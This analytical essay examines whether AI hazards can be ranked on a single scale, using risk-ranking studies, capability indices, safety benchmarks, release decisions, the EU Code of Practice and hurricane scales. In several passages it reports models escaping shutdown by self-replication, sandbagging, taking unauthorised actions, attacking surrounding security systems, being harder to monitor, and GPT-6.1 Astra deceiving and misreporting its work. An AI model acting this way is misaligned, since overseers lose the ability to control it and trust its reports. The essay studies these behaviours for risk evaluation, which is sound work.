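Groups of people have ranked very different risks with some success. *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)* (Florig, Morgan and colleagues, 2001) describes a method in which experts define the risks, choose the attributes that matter and summarize each risk on a standard sheet, which other people then use to rank the risks. To test the method, the researchers invented a middle school with 22 health and safety risks to its students. They also gave participants a chart that ranked the risks separately on each attribute. Participants in effect had to turn a set of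 risk profiles into one ranked list.

Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, had 218 risk managers rank risks individually and in groups. Each person and group used two procedures. In the holistic one, they considered each risk as a whole and put the risks in order. In the other, they judged how important each attribute was, and the researchers calculated a ranking from those judgements.

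The two procedures gave reasonably consistent rankings for both individuals and groups. Morgan and colleagues took this as a sign that both capture an underlying idea of riskiness. Different people and groups also produced similar rankings, although they did not always agree on which attributes mattered most. Participants were very satisfied with their groups' decision process and results.

Later studies extended the method to other kinds of harm. Henry Willis and colleagues (2004) used it for risks to the environment. The RAND doctoral dissertation *Comparing Homeland Security Risks Using a Deliberative Risk Ranking Methodology* (2013) applied it to the hazards that the US Department of Homeland Security manages, including natural disasters and terrorist attacks. It found enough consistency, agreement and satisfaction to recommend the method for that field.

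Three years earlier, the US National Research Council had reviewed the department's risk analysis and advised against putting terrorism and natural disasters on a single numerical scale, concluding that the result would not be meaningful. Records of floods and storms support fairly good estimates, but terrorists choose their targets and change their plans in response to defences. A single measure also needs weights for different kinds of harm, and it may be unclear whose values should set them.

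The council still thought qualitative comparisons could help officials. Its objections were that terrorism is hard to measure and that the two hazards lack a common unit, so the review does not support the stronger claim that the hazards cannot be ranked. Participants in the RAND study ranked hazards without first converting every harm into one unit, which is consistent with this reading.

However, the ranking exercises asked for complete lists, so participants had no way to report that two risks were incomparable. Some agreement would have appeared even if many pairs were incomparable. Suppose two officials rank risks A, B, C and D. Both put D first because it is higher than the others on every attribute, and each orders the remaining three by drawing lots. They agree on all three pairs that include D and, on average, on half of the other three, so they agree on 75 per cent of pairs overall.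 To test comparability, researchers would need to report agreement separately for the pairs in which neither risk is higher on every attribute.

The risk managers' rankings may have been similar partly because, in some pairs, one risk was higher than the other on every attribute. People who disagree about the importance of the attributes will still rank such a pair in the same order. The managers may also have shared a habit, such as looking first at the number of deaths. A shared habit is useful to a regulator, and on Broome's account it is a legitimate way to settle a vague case, but it does not show that a correct order already existed.

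The choice of risks matters too. The school exercise covered only risks to the health or safety of one group of students, so it did not compare harms to different populations, or deaths with a loss of political freedom. The homeland security study covered a wider range of hazards, but neither study included anything like a permanent loss of control over AI systems.

A more informative experiment would let participants leave pairs unranked and then apply the small-improvement test. Researchers would make one hazard slightly less severe and ask again. People who now ranked it as less dangerous might have regarded the original pair as tied. Those who still gave no ranking would receive more evidence, in case they had known too little. If they still could not decide, researchers could ask whether a coin toss would be an acceptable way to settle which is worse. People who said yes would be treating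 the pair as Broome does, and people who said no would be closer to Chang or Raz. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI hazards.

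## Do capabilities and safety properties rise together?

Incomparable pairs such as A and B matter only if developers build systems like them. If every hazard rose together as models improved, the stronger of any two models would dominate the weaker. Real systems would then form a chain, and a single ladder would lose very little information. If models improve in different directions, a ladder still ranks them, but the ranking depends on assumptions about which hazard matters more.

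### How often one system dominates another

Suppose systems X and Y each have a score on d measures, the measures are unrelated, and the scores are fine enough that ties never occur. On each measure, X has an even chance of scoring higher. The chance that X is higher on all of them is (1/2)^d, and Y has the same chance, so

chance that one dominates the other = 2 × (1/2)^d = 2^(1−d).

Correlation between the measures raises the chance that either X or Y is ahead on all of them. Suppose the gap between X and Y on each measure is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that measure, and that all these parts are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero. Any two measures then have a correlation of 0.5. X is ahead on all d measures only if the shared part outweighs every specific part that favours Y. This is as likely as one particular number being the largest of d + 1 random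 draws, so the chance is 1/(d + 1). Y has the same chance, so the chance that one of them is ahead on every measure is 2/(d + 1). The last column of the table comes from a numerical calculation with the same kind of bell curve.

| Number of measures | Unrelated | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 77% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 65% |
| 5 | 6.25% | 33% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 40% |

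Even fairly strong correlation leaves many pairs unranked once there are ten measures. Coarse grades allow more pairs to be ranked, because a system can dominate another even if the two tie on some hazards. With three hazards and three levels for each, dominance ranks 54 per cent of all possible pairs of profiles, compared with 25 per cent for unrelated continuous scores.

### A common factor in capabilities

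The research organisation Epoch AI calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index by assuming that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D))).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. If s is 0.1 and D is 140, a model at 130 should score 27 per cent and a model at 150 should score 73 per cent. Epoch estimates all these quantities together, so it can compare a model tested only on old, easy benchmarks with one tested only on new, hard ones, provided enough other models link the two sets. A model needs at least four benchmark results to get a capability score.

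Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but warns that other things people care about may not rise in equal steps with the score. It also warns that a highly specialised model can score low despite being very capable in its own field.

The index works because benchmark results largely agree. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median pairwise rank correlation of 0.73. Agreement was only slightly lower between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding (0.68), than between those from the same category (0.79). At a correlation of 0.73, two benchmarks would rank roughly 77 per cent of model pairs in the same order.

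Researchers can also measure how much of the variation in scores a single factor explains. They usually use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published after the release of Gemini 3, the first component captured about half the variation. All its weights were positive, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

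The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. Models with high scores on it did well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and badly at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, which explains the word "Claudiness" in the title.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reported a much larger first component, which accounted for 90 per cent of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks. It cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which found about 66 per cent across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. The figures are hard to compare, partly because the studies used different numbers of tests. The first component must account for at least 20 per cent of the variation with five tests, even if the tests are uncorrelated, but only about 8 per cent with 12. Krakauer's 19 models also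 ranged from Llama 2 to OpenAI's first reasoning models, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

When Krakauer analysed four benchmarks separately for each period, the common factor first grew and then shrank.

| Period of release | Models | Variation captured by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
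| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He suggests that reasoning models split the general factor into one for careful search and one for broad recall, but acknowledges that the four models behind the last row are too few to confirm a second factor. The number of factors is also in dispute. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one study in 2023 found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another found only one.

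The reason the common factor exists matters for hazards, and Epoch describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models that are good at everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But in the contingent world, a developer could put great effort into hacking skill and none into biology, and the resulting model might break a correlation that had held for years. Epoch regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

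### Opposite orders among leading models

Even when test scores share a strong common factor, two top models can swap ranks by large margins from one test to another. In results OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 beat Astra on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert-written questions, by 63.6 to 57.2 per cent when both could use tools. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments, ARC Prize put Astra ahead by 62.7 to 30.16 per cent. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the common software through which models take the test.

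Neither model dominates the other on these two tests. An index would still rank them, but the order would depend on the weight given to each test. The reversal shows that the newest models can differ in their mix of abilities as well as in their overall level. Because both tests measure general abilities, it does not show that either model is more dangerous in one domain and less dangerous in another.

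### Fourteen models on nine safety tests

Safety properties, such as honesty or resistance to misuse, could vary with the same common factor as capabilities. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues scored dozens of language models on general capability and checked how closely their safety benchmark results correlated with that score. Many benchmarks correlated strongly, so a developer could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Later tests have tried to avoid this. MASK, for example, separates honesty from knowledge by first establishing what a model believes and then checking whether it contradicts that belief under pressure.

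*DeepSight* scores 14 models on MASK and eight other tests, including ones for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in an evaluation), manipulation and hazardous knowledge. Each score is a percentage, and a higher one means safer behaviour. Dominance, which here places the safer model higher, ranks only two of the 91 pairs of models.

| Model | Dominates | Why it dominates no others |
|---|---|---|
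| GPT-4o | Gemma-3-27B | Each of the other 12 beats it on at least one test |
| Llama-3.3-70B | InternLM3-8B | Only one other model scores lower on Sandbagging, and that model beats Llama on RUP |
| GPT-5.2 | None | Four models score lower on Sandbagging, but each beats it on another test |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None | Only DeepSeek-R1 scores lower on WMDP, and it beats Claude on Sandbagging |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Mistral-Small-24B, Gemma-3-27B | None | Every model below them on EvalFaking beats them on MASK |
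| Gemini-3-Flash, DeepSeek-R1, InternLM3-8B, GLM-4.5-Air | None | Each has the lowest score of all on at least one test |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, Doubao-Seed-1.6-flash | None | They tie for the lowest score on Manipulation, and each beats the other elsewhere |
| Qwen3-30B | None | It ties with GLM-4.5-Air for the lowest score on DeceptionBench, and GLM beats it elsewhere |

Two pairs in 91 is about 2 per cent. The expected share is 0.4 per cent for nine unrelated measures and 20 per cent for nine measures with a correlation of 0.5. The safety scores therefore look much closer to unrelated than the capability benchmarks do, although two pairs are too few to estimate the correlation reliably.

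*DeepSight* reports that no model comes first on more than two dimensions. This is true only if ties are excluded, because GPT-4o has the best score outright on two tests and ties for the best on two more. Kimi-K2-Thinking has the highest average but ties for the worst score on Manipulation, at 1.11 per cent.

The disagreement arises partly because some safety properties get better and others get worse as models improve. Reasoning models were more manipulative, averaging 11.6 per cent on the manipulation test against around 30 per cent for the others. Larger models tended to be more honest. Open models with more than 30 billion parameters averaged 47 per cent on MASK and 80 per cent on DeceptionBench, against 40 and 67 per cent for smaller ones. A larger model with better reasoning could therefore be both more honest and more manipulative than its predecessor, in which case neither would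 dominate the other.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's seven areas

Shanghai AI Lab, which produced *DeepSight*, also tests models by area of risk. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) placed models in a green zone for routine use, a yellow zone for stronger controls or a red zone for suspending development or use. Version 1.5 (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven areas.

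| Area | Verdict in July 2025 | New results in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | All green | No model completed the longest chain of attacks |
| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow | Every model changed other models' votes in most trials |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Training data with 1% flawed medical answers still made models less honest |
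| Uncontrolled AI research | All green | Most models behaved less safely after learning from their own past successes |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Some older models copied themselves to escape a shutdown |
| Collusion | No zone | No update |

The same generation of models was in the green zone in one area and the yellow zone in another, so the models were closer to danger in some areas than in others. The zones don't show whether the same models were the most dangerous in each area. The 2026 edition gives enough detail to check this for ten models and three areas.

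| Model | Cyber attack score (0 to 1) | Success in changing votes | Unsafe actions after learning from past successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.335 | 77.4% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.280 | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-max | 0.190 | 87.5% | 72.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 0.170 | 94.4% | 77.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.166 | 83.6% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.161 | 92.7% | 77.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.153 | 68.0% | 75% |
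| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.075 | 91.7% | 77.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.063 | 71.4% | 65% |
| Grok 4 | 0.012 | 79.2% | 75% |

The cyber score covers 32 simulated environments, and a model passes one if it succeeds in any of five attempts. For the last column, Liu and colleagues gave agents a memory of earlier actions, such as offering refunds without permission, that had earned good feedback. They then tested the agents on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The table shows the average across the four fields.

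On cyber attack and vote-changing alone, one model dominates the other in 22 of the 45 pairs (49 per cent), close to the 50 per cent expected if the scores were unrelated. Adding the third measure reduces this to 15 pairs (33 per cent), slightly above the 25 per cent expected for three unrelated measures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best at cyber attack and the only model that never behaved unsafely in the third test.

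In the cyber results, Liu and colleagues write that no model got past up-to-date defences, but their table shows three models each doing so once. Removing those successes lowers the three models' scores but doesn't change the order of the ten models, so the counts stay the same.

### Noise, test formats and safeguards

Measurement error makes dominance look rarer than it is. Suppose X is safer than Y on nine properties, and each test has a 90 per cent chance of ranking them correctly. If the errors are independent, all nine tests are correct only 39 per cent of the time (0.9^9). A single wrong result makes the pair look incomparable. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard and warn that the leaderboard's scores contain substantial measurement noise.

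*DeepSight* has several near misses of this kind. GPT-4o would dominate six more models if it did not fall short on one test each, by between 0.09 and 2.59 points. On RUP, every score is a multiple of 3.125 per cent, which suggests that the test has only 32 questions. If so, chance alone would typically move the score of a model that is right 90 per cent of the time by about five points.

As a rough check, if we ignore any shortfall of up to four points on each test, dominance ranks 14 of the 91 pairs instead of two. Noise could account for some of the disagreement, but in the other 77 pairs, each member still trails the other by more than four points on at least one test.

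Other features of the tests can make scores look more closely related than the underlying abilities are. If most tests use multiple-choice questions, skill at answering them will raise the scores on those tests together. A shared judge can have a similar effect. Liu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide whether agents had behaved safely in several experiments, so any bias in its judgments, such as favouring a certain writing style, could affect all of those results.

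The choice of models matters at least as much. Suppose a score is the sum of general ability and a test-specific part with a variance of 1. Across many years of models, general ability might have a variance of 9, which gives a correlation of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 between tests. Among models from a single season, the variance might be only 0.25, and the correlation falls to 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2. With two tests, dominance would rank about 86 per cent of pairs in the first group and 56 per cent in the second. Epoch warns that its own correlations also depend on which models are included.

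The range of models cannot fully explain the contrast between capabilities and safety, however. The first Shanghai study reported 11 capability benchmarks for 18 models, three of them in two modes. Dominance ranks 80 of the 210 pairs, or 38 per cent, close to what a correlation of 0.75 would produce with 11 measures. *DeepSight* also covers models from small to leading and uses fewer tests, but dominance ranks only 2 per cent of its pairs.

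Safeguards can also change how models rank on safety. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues let agents search for software that contained malicious code. Of ten models, Gemini 3 Pro used the code most often, in 95 per cent of cases. After the researchers added a single instruction to treat outside code as potentially unsafe, Gemini used it least often, in under 3 per cent of cases. The rate for Doubao-Seed-1.8 fell only from 88 to 83 per cent.

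Even within one hazard, which of two models ranks higher can depend on the test. Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the highest success rate of the ten models at changing votes, but the lowest at reversing another model's attitude. GPT-5.2's low score on votes could mean that it is less persuasive or less willing to manipulate. A capability level should reflect only persuasiveness, because someone who removes the model's safeguards may be able to remove its reluctance too. Some of the disagreement between safety tests may therefore come from differences in training that an attacker could undo.

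### What this means for a single index

A general capability index may predict a specific hazard badly, even when one model is clearly more capable than another. DeepSeek-R1 matched or beat DeepSeek-V3 on all 11 capability benchmarks in the first Shanghai study. In the later self-replication test, an outside process kept shutting down copies of the agent, which had instructions to keep its service running. V3 launched at least one new copy in 90 per cent of trials and escaped to a separate deployment in 50 per cent. R1 launched a copy in only 20 per cent and never escaped.

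The other tests give mixed results. Liu and colleagues report that models with stronger reasoning succeeded more often in hacking exercises, and that more capable models were better at persuading people. But they found no simple relation between general capability and vote-changing, and greater scale and capability did not guarantee honesty. Hacking skill is probably close enough to general coding ability for an index to track it. Manipulation and deception depend more on how a developer trains a model to behave.

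Two models released a month apart may differ much more in their hazards than in their general scores. So even if perplexity measured general ability perfectly, OpenAI's proposed limit would be more useful for deciding when a new generation of models needs fresh tests than for choosing safeguards for those two models.

Researchers could test how much any index misses by using it to predict each hazard score and publishing the errors. If the errors were small for hacking but large for manipulation, a regulator could rely on the index for hacking and require direct tests for manipulation. Epoch already calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber attack. The mathematics and software indices use a subset of the benchmarks in the general index, but the cyber index adds tests from outside it. A model whose cyber index was well above its general index would merit closer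 testing, even if its overall score were unremarkable.

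## Do decisions need a complete ranking?

A regulator who relies on an index for hacking and direct tests for manipulation has two results for each model and no overall order. The two results are enough for an absolute decision, such as whether a developer may release a system with certain safeguards, because the regulator only has to check the system against a standard, such as an acceptance region. Comparative decisions are harder, as when a buyer asks whether a new version is at least as safe as the old one, or an inspector has to choose which system to visit first.

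Even so, only some comparative decisions need more than a partial order.

| Decision | What it requires |
|---|---|
| May a developer release this system with these safeguards? | A standard |
| Is the new version at least as safe as the old one? | A verdict on one pair, and a default in case there is none |
| Which system should an inspector visit first? | A shortlist of systems that no other system dominates, and a way to pick one |
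| Which systems are the most dangerous tenth on the market? | A ranking that separates that tenth from the rest |
| How much should each developer pay into a compensation fund? | Estimates of expected harm |

An inspector with a shortlist of three can draw lots, because the draw decides only where to go. A regulator who puts extra duties on the most dangerous tenth of systems can't draw lots as easily, because a developer just inside the tenth could fairly ask why a competitor just outside it has none of those duties. The compensation fund needs a measure of how much more dangerous one system is than another, which no ranking provides.

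### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI released one model with a Critical cyber rating and withheld its successor because of the successor's behaviour. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) judged the first model, GPT-6 Astra, in absolute terms. It rated the model Critical in cybersecurity, but OpenAI believed that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough for release. OpenAI released it two days later, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

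OpenAI considered malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first. To test the models' own conduct, it gave them very hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did.

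However, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to attack software suppliers without authorisation in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* also described Astra as harder to monitor through its written reasoning, so neither model was clearly safer on every measure.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Mint added that it had improved on "laziness", or slacking off when a task gets difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on authorisation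 and on how it reported its work.

The new model was therefore better than the old one in one respect and worse in others. OpenAI did not have to decide whether the extra persistence outweighed the deception, because the model failed a standard and persistence could not make up for that failure.

Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that in October OpenAI released another Critical model to all users on several paid ChatGPT plans. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which was either also Critical or in a lower tier, so the cyber tier does not explain that decision. The reasons concerned honesty and obedience, which OpenAI's three capability categories do not grade.

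The tier also doesn't reflect the terms of release. GPT-6 Astra is rated Critical whether the user is a tester with access to its advanced cyber skills or an ordinary user whose requests it refuses.

### "Similarly safe or safer"

Providers of general-purpose models can follow the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers safety and security, which the European Commission says concerns only the few providers whose models pose systemic risk.

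According to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a provider need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model reports if its model counts as "similarly safe or safer". An encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, says that a provider can also skip independent external evaluation if it shows that its model is similarly safe to one that already complies with the Code. The two models need "comparable performance on benchmarks" and similar characteristics, such as architecture.

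This comes close to dominance if assessors apply it to each benchmark separately. A model that is weaker than the reference model at biology but much stronger at hacking would then fail. If they averaged the scores, its weakness in biology could hide its strength in hacking.

Even applied separately, "comparable" is looser than dominance because it tolerates small differences. When each model is compared only with the one before, these differences can add up over a series of models, like small increases in expected deaths. A regulator can prevent this by comparing each model with one that was fully assessed, rather than one that qualified by comparison.

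An assessor can't compare architectures by dominance, because one design is not higher or lower than another. The assessor has to judge whether a difference in design could make the model more dangerous.

The exemption still works without a complete ranking. A and B, the biology and cyber specialists, would each fail a comparison with the other, so both providers would have the ordinary duties and nobody would have to decide which model was worse. The article also notes that providers usually have enough information only about their own models, so most comparisons will probably be between models from the same company. Those models are likely to be more alike than A and B.

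### Matching competitors' safeguards

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (April 2026) commits the company to a more demanding comparison. The commitment covers models that cross the policy's threshold for automated research, and it applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. In that case, Anthropic promises to "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture" of those competitors, and to delay development and deployment until it does.

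The promise is hard to apply when companies are strong in different areas. In this invented example, a higher grade means stronger protection.

| Company | Security against theft | Safeguards against misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 2 |
| Competitor X | 2 | 3 |
| Competitor Y | 4 | 1 |

If Anthropic has to match every competitor on every measure, it needs a 4 for security and a 3 for misuse. No company in the table has reached that combination, so Anthropic would have to delay its models until it was better overall than anyone else. With more competitors and more measures, the requirement could become very hard to meet.

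A weaker reading requires only that no competitor be at least as good as Anthropic on both measures and better on one. Anthropic already passes this test. But if X were the only competitor, Anthropic could cut its misuse safeguards to 0 and still pass, because its security would still be stronger than X's.

The word "overall" suggests a third reading, under which strong security can make up for weaker misuse safeguards. The result depends on the weights. If both measures count equally, all three companies score 5. If security counts double, the scores are 8 for Anthropic, 7 for X and 9 for Y, so Anthropic has to catch up with Y. If misuse counts double, the scores are 7, 8 and 6, and Anthropic has to catch up with X. These sums also assume equal steps between grades, so Anthropic would do better to estimate how much harm remains likely under each company's safeguards.

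Another clause in the policy gives some support to the third reading. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily to delay. This limit would be odd if Anthropic already had to delay whenever a competitor was ahead on any single safeguard. However, the clauses apply in different situations, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

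Anthropic would also have to judge competitors' safeguards from outside, and it promises only to make its best efforts to do so. Companies have good reasons to keep details of their security secret. Anthropic would decide for itself whether it has caught up, even though a delay would hurt its own business.

The policy uses a simpler test if Anthropic clearly leads the field. Anthropic then needs a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, and it delays its work as needed while it keeps a significant lead. Anthropic has to know that it is ahead, but it doesn't have to compare its safeguards with anyone else's.

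### Choosing when nothing is best

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Amartya Sen distinguished two standards for a choice. An option is *optimal* if it is at least as good as every other option. It is *maximal* if no other option is better. The optimal and maximal options are the same when the ranking is complete, but a partial order may have several maximal options and no optimal one.

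Sen illustrated this with the old story of a donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. If the donkey can't rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal. It can sensibly eat either, since starving is worse than both.

Similarly, a ministry that must choose A, B or D for its staff should reject D, which is more dangerous than the other two. It can then choose between A and B on price, without claiming that its choice is safer.

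The donkey's reasoning is less useful for release decisions. Starving is clearly the donkey's worst option, but a regulator who approves neither model may lose some benefits while avoiding some danger. Waiting can therefore be maximal too, meaning that no other option ranks above it, so the regulator still needs a standard for when a system is safe enough.

Repeatedly choosing maximal options can also lead to a bad result. Suppose a regulator lets a developer replace a model unless the new one is more dangerous than the one it replaces. The first model has the profile (1,0), where the first number is its biology hazard level and the second is its cyber attack hazard level. The developer replaces it with a (0,2) model, and later replaces that with a (2,1) model. Both replacements pass because each new model is incomparable with the one before it, but the last model is more dangerous than the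 original on both hazards.

The regulator could stop this by comparing each new model with every earlier one. Or it could require each new model to be no higher on any hazard than the one it replaces. A series of replacements under that rule can never end above the starting point on any hazard.

### How people can exploit a default

A regulator who compares two systems needs a default for incomparable pairs. The simplest default is to allow a new model unless it is shown to be worse, but developers can easily get around this. As with splitting biology into two hazards, a developer can add a test on which a more dangerous new model does better than the old one. The two models then become incomparable, so the regulator allows the new one.

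The model may even have made a real improvement on the extra measure. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra's progress in reducing laziness would have been enough to make it "not worse" than its predecessor under this kind of rule.

**Treating the new system as the stricter case** means a developer gains nothing by adding a favourable test, because it must still show that the model is no worse on every other test. But it also gives competitors a reason to demand more tests. If each test is independently right 90 per cent of the time, a model that is safer in every respect will pass all the tests in a set of three 73 per cent of the time, but in a set of 20 only 12 per cent of the time.

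A developer can exploit the same default by repeating the tests. If a model is worse on one of nine properties, it has about a 4 per cent chance of passing all nine tests by luck. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once rises to about 36 per cent. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the number of attempts in advance or requiring the developer to report them all.

Under this default, developers also get no credit for partial improvements. A developer who greatly reduces the biological danger but slightly increases the danger from cyberattacks gets the same duties as one who improved nothing.

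**Reviewing the pair by hand** allows for such improvements, but it also lets a developer facing a bad automatic verdict add one favourable measure to trigger a review, then lobby the reviewers. The risk is greater if the reviewers work for the developer. Anthropic's policy has a partial safeguard. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if the argument that other developers' systems already pose similar risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Reviewers could also publish their reasons, so that outsiders can check whether they treat similar cases alike.

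**Keeping the present state** makes the result depend on which system came first. Whichever of A and B is already on sale stays on sale, and the other has to wait. A developer can exploit this by releasing a model before anyone has finished testing it, which makes that model the present state. The default can also keep a dangerous system in use when its possible replacement is better in most respects.

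Keeping the status quo is easier to accept as a temporary measure. Users still had GPT-6 Astra while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the announcement, according to the-geek.ru's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

Under any of these defaults, regulators can make gaming harder by fixing the list of measures before they see the results. If someone later finds a new hazard, regulators can use it to tighten the rules for the current model but not to excuse a failure on an existing measure. They can add a measure of that hazard to the full list for the next model.

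### Hurricane scales

Choosing without a ranking is useful only if people can understand several grades at once. Hurricane warnings provide some evidence, because meteorologists have proposed replacing a scale that covers one hazard with one that covers three.

The Saffir-Simpson scale grades hurricanes from 1 to 5 by their highest sustained wind speed. It leaves out rain and storm surge, the seawater that a storm pushes ashore. *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that surge causes 49 per cent of deaths in American hurricanes, rain 27 per cent and wind only 8 per cent. Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,800 people in 2005, mostly through extreme flooding, but ranked only as category 3.

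Bloemendaal, de Moel and colleagues, in *Adequately Reflecting the Severity of Tropical Cyclones*, proposed the Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale. It grades wind, surge and rain separately from 1 to 5, then combines them by three rules:

- The overall category is never lower than the highest of the three grades.
- If two hazards share a grade of 3 or more, the overall category is one higher than that grade.
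- The overall category reaches its maximum of 6 if two hazards are at 5, or if two are at 4 and one is at 5.

A storm like Katrina, with grades of 3 for wind, 5 for surge and 2 for rain, gets an overall category of 5. These rules keep some information that the worst-case rule loses. A similar rule for AI systems would put D (2,2,1) above A (2,0,0), because D has two grades of 2 and A has only one. It would also have to assume that equal grades on different hazards are about equally serious.

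Mol and colleagues tested the new scale online in autumn 2024 with 4,000 people from American coastal states. Each participant read warnings about ten invented hurricanes, which gave the wind speed, surge height and rainfall. Half the participants also saw the Saffir-Simpson category, while the other half saw the new overall category and the three separate grades.

| Average result | Saffir-Simpson | New scale |
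|---|---|---|
| Storms for which people identified the main hazard, out of 10 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Intention to evacuate (1 to 5), for four storms that the new scale puts at least two categories higher | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Intention to evacuate (1 to 5), for two storms in the same category on both scales | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Storms for which people would use sandbags, out of the same four | 3.16 | 3.24 |

With the new scale, people were much better at identifying the main hazard, but their plans changed less. The rise in intention to evacuate from the four more dangerous storms was small but statistically significant. The difference in plans for sandbags did not meet the researchers' strict preset standard of significance, and plans to protect windows did not differ meaningfully.

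Intention to evacuate fell more for the other two storms, which was unexpected. Mol and colleagues suggest that eight feet of surge may sound alarming until a warning labels it category 2. If so, the separate grades corrected an overreaction. But one of these storms was category 3, the level at which people often decide to leave, so the researchers want that result studied further.

We can't tell from the experiment whether the separate grades or the new overall category made the difference, because participants saw both together. The quiz also favoured the new scale, because the correct answer was the hazard with the highest grade, which people could read directly from the warning. The results show that some people can use a simple profile, but not necessarily that they understand storms better. Many participants in both groups got no more than one answer right, partly because the marking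 was strict. With more lenient marking, the overall average rose from 2.5 to 5, and participants who saw the new scale still did better.

Four of the five researchers had also helped to propose the new scale. The team registered its hypotheses before collecting the data, which limits the room for picking favourable results, and reported the results that went against those hypotheses. *Reconsidering the Saffir-Simpson Scale* (Paxton, Collins and Myers, 2024), a separate study based on focus groups, recommended separate ratings for wind, surge and rain to suit the needs of different audiences.

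A safety official at an AI company has more time and training than a family reading a storm warning, so the official should be able to manage a profile with three grades. But hurricane forecasters can give wind in miles per hour and surge in feet. Readers of an AI profile who doubt a grade have no equally clear quantities to consult.

### Clarity and discretion

Because a single scale is clear, people tend to use it for decisions it doesn't fit. Mol and colleagues describe an earlier survey about Hurricane Sally, which made landfall in 2020 as a category 2 storm with about 30 inches of rain. Some people said they usually evacuate only for category 3 or higher, and many were surprised by the rain. Their rule was easy to follow, but the category doesn't measure rain, which was the main danger. A company that requires strict safeguards only when a model is rated Critical for cyber attack could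 make the same mistake with a deceptive model.

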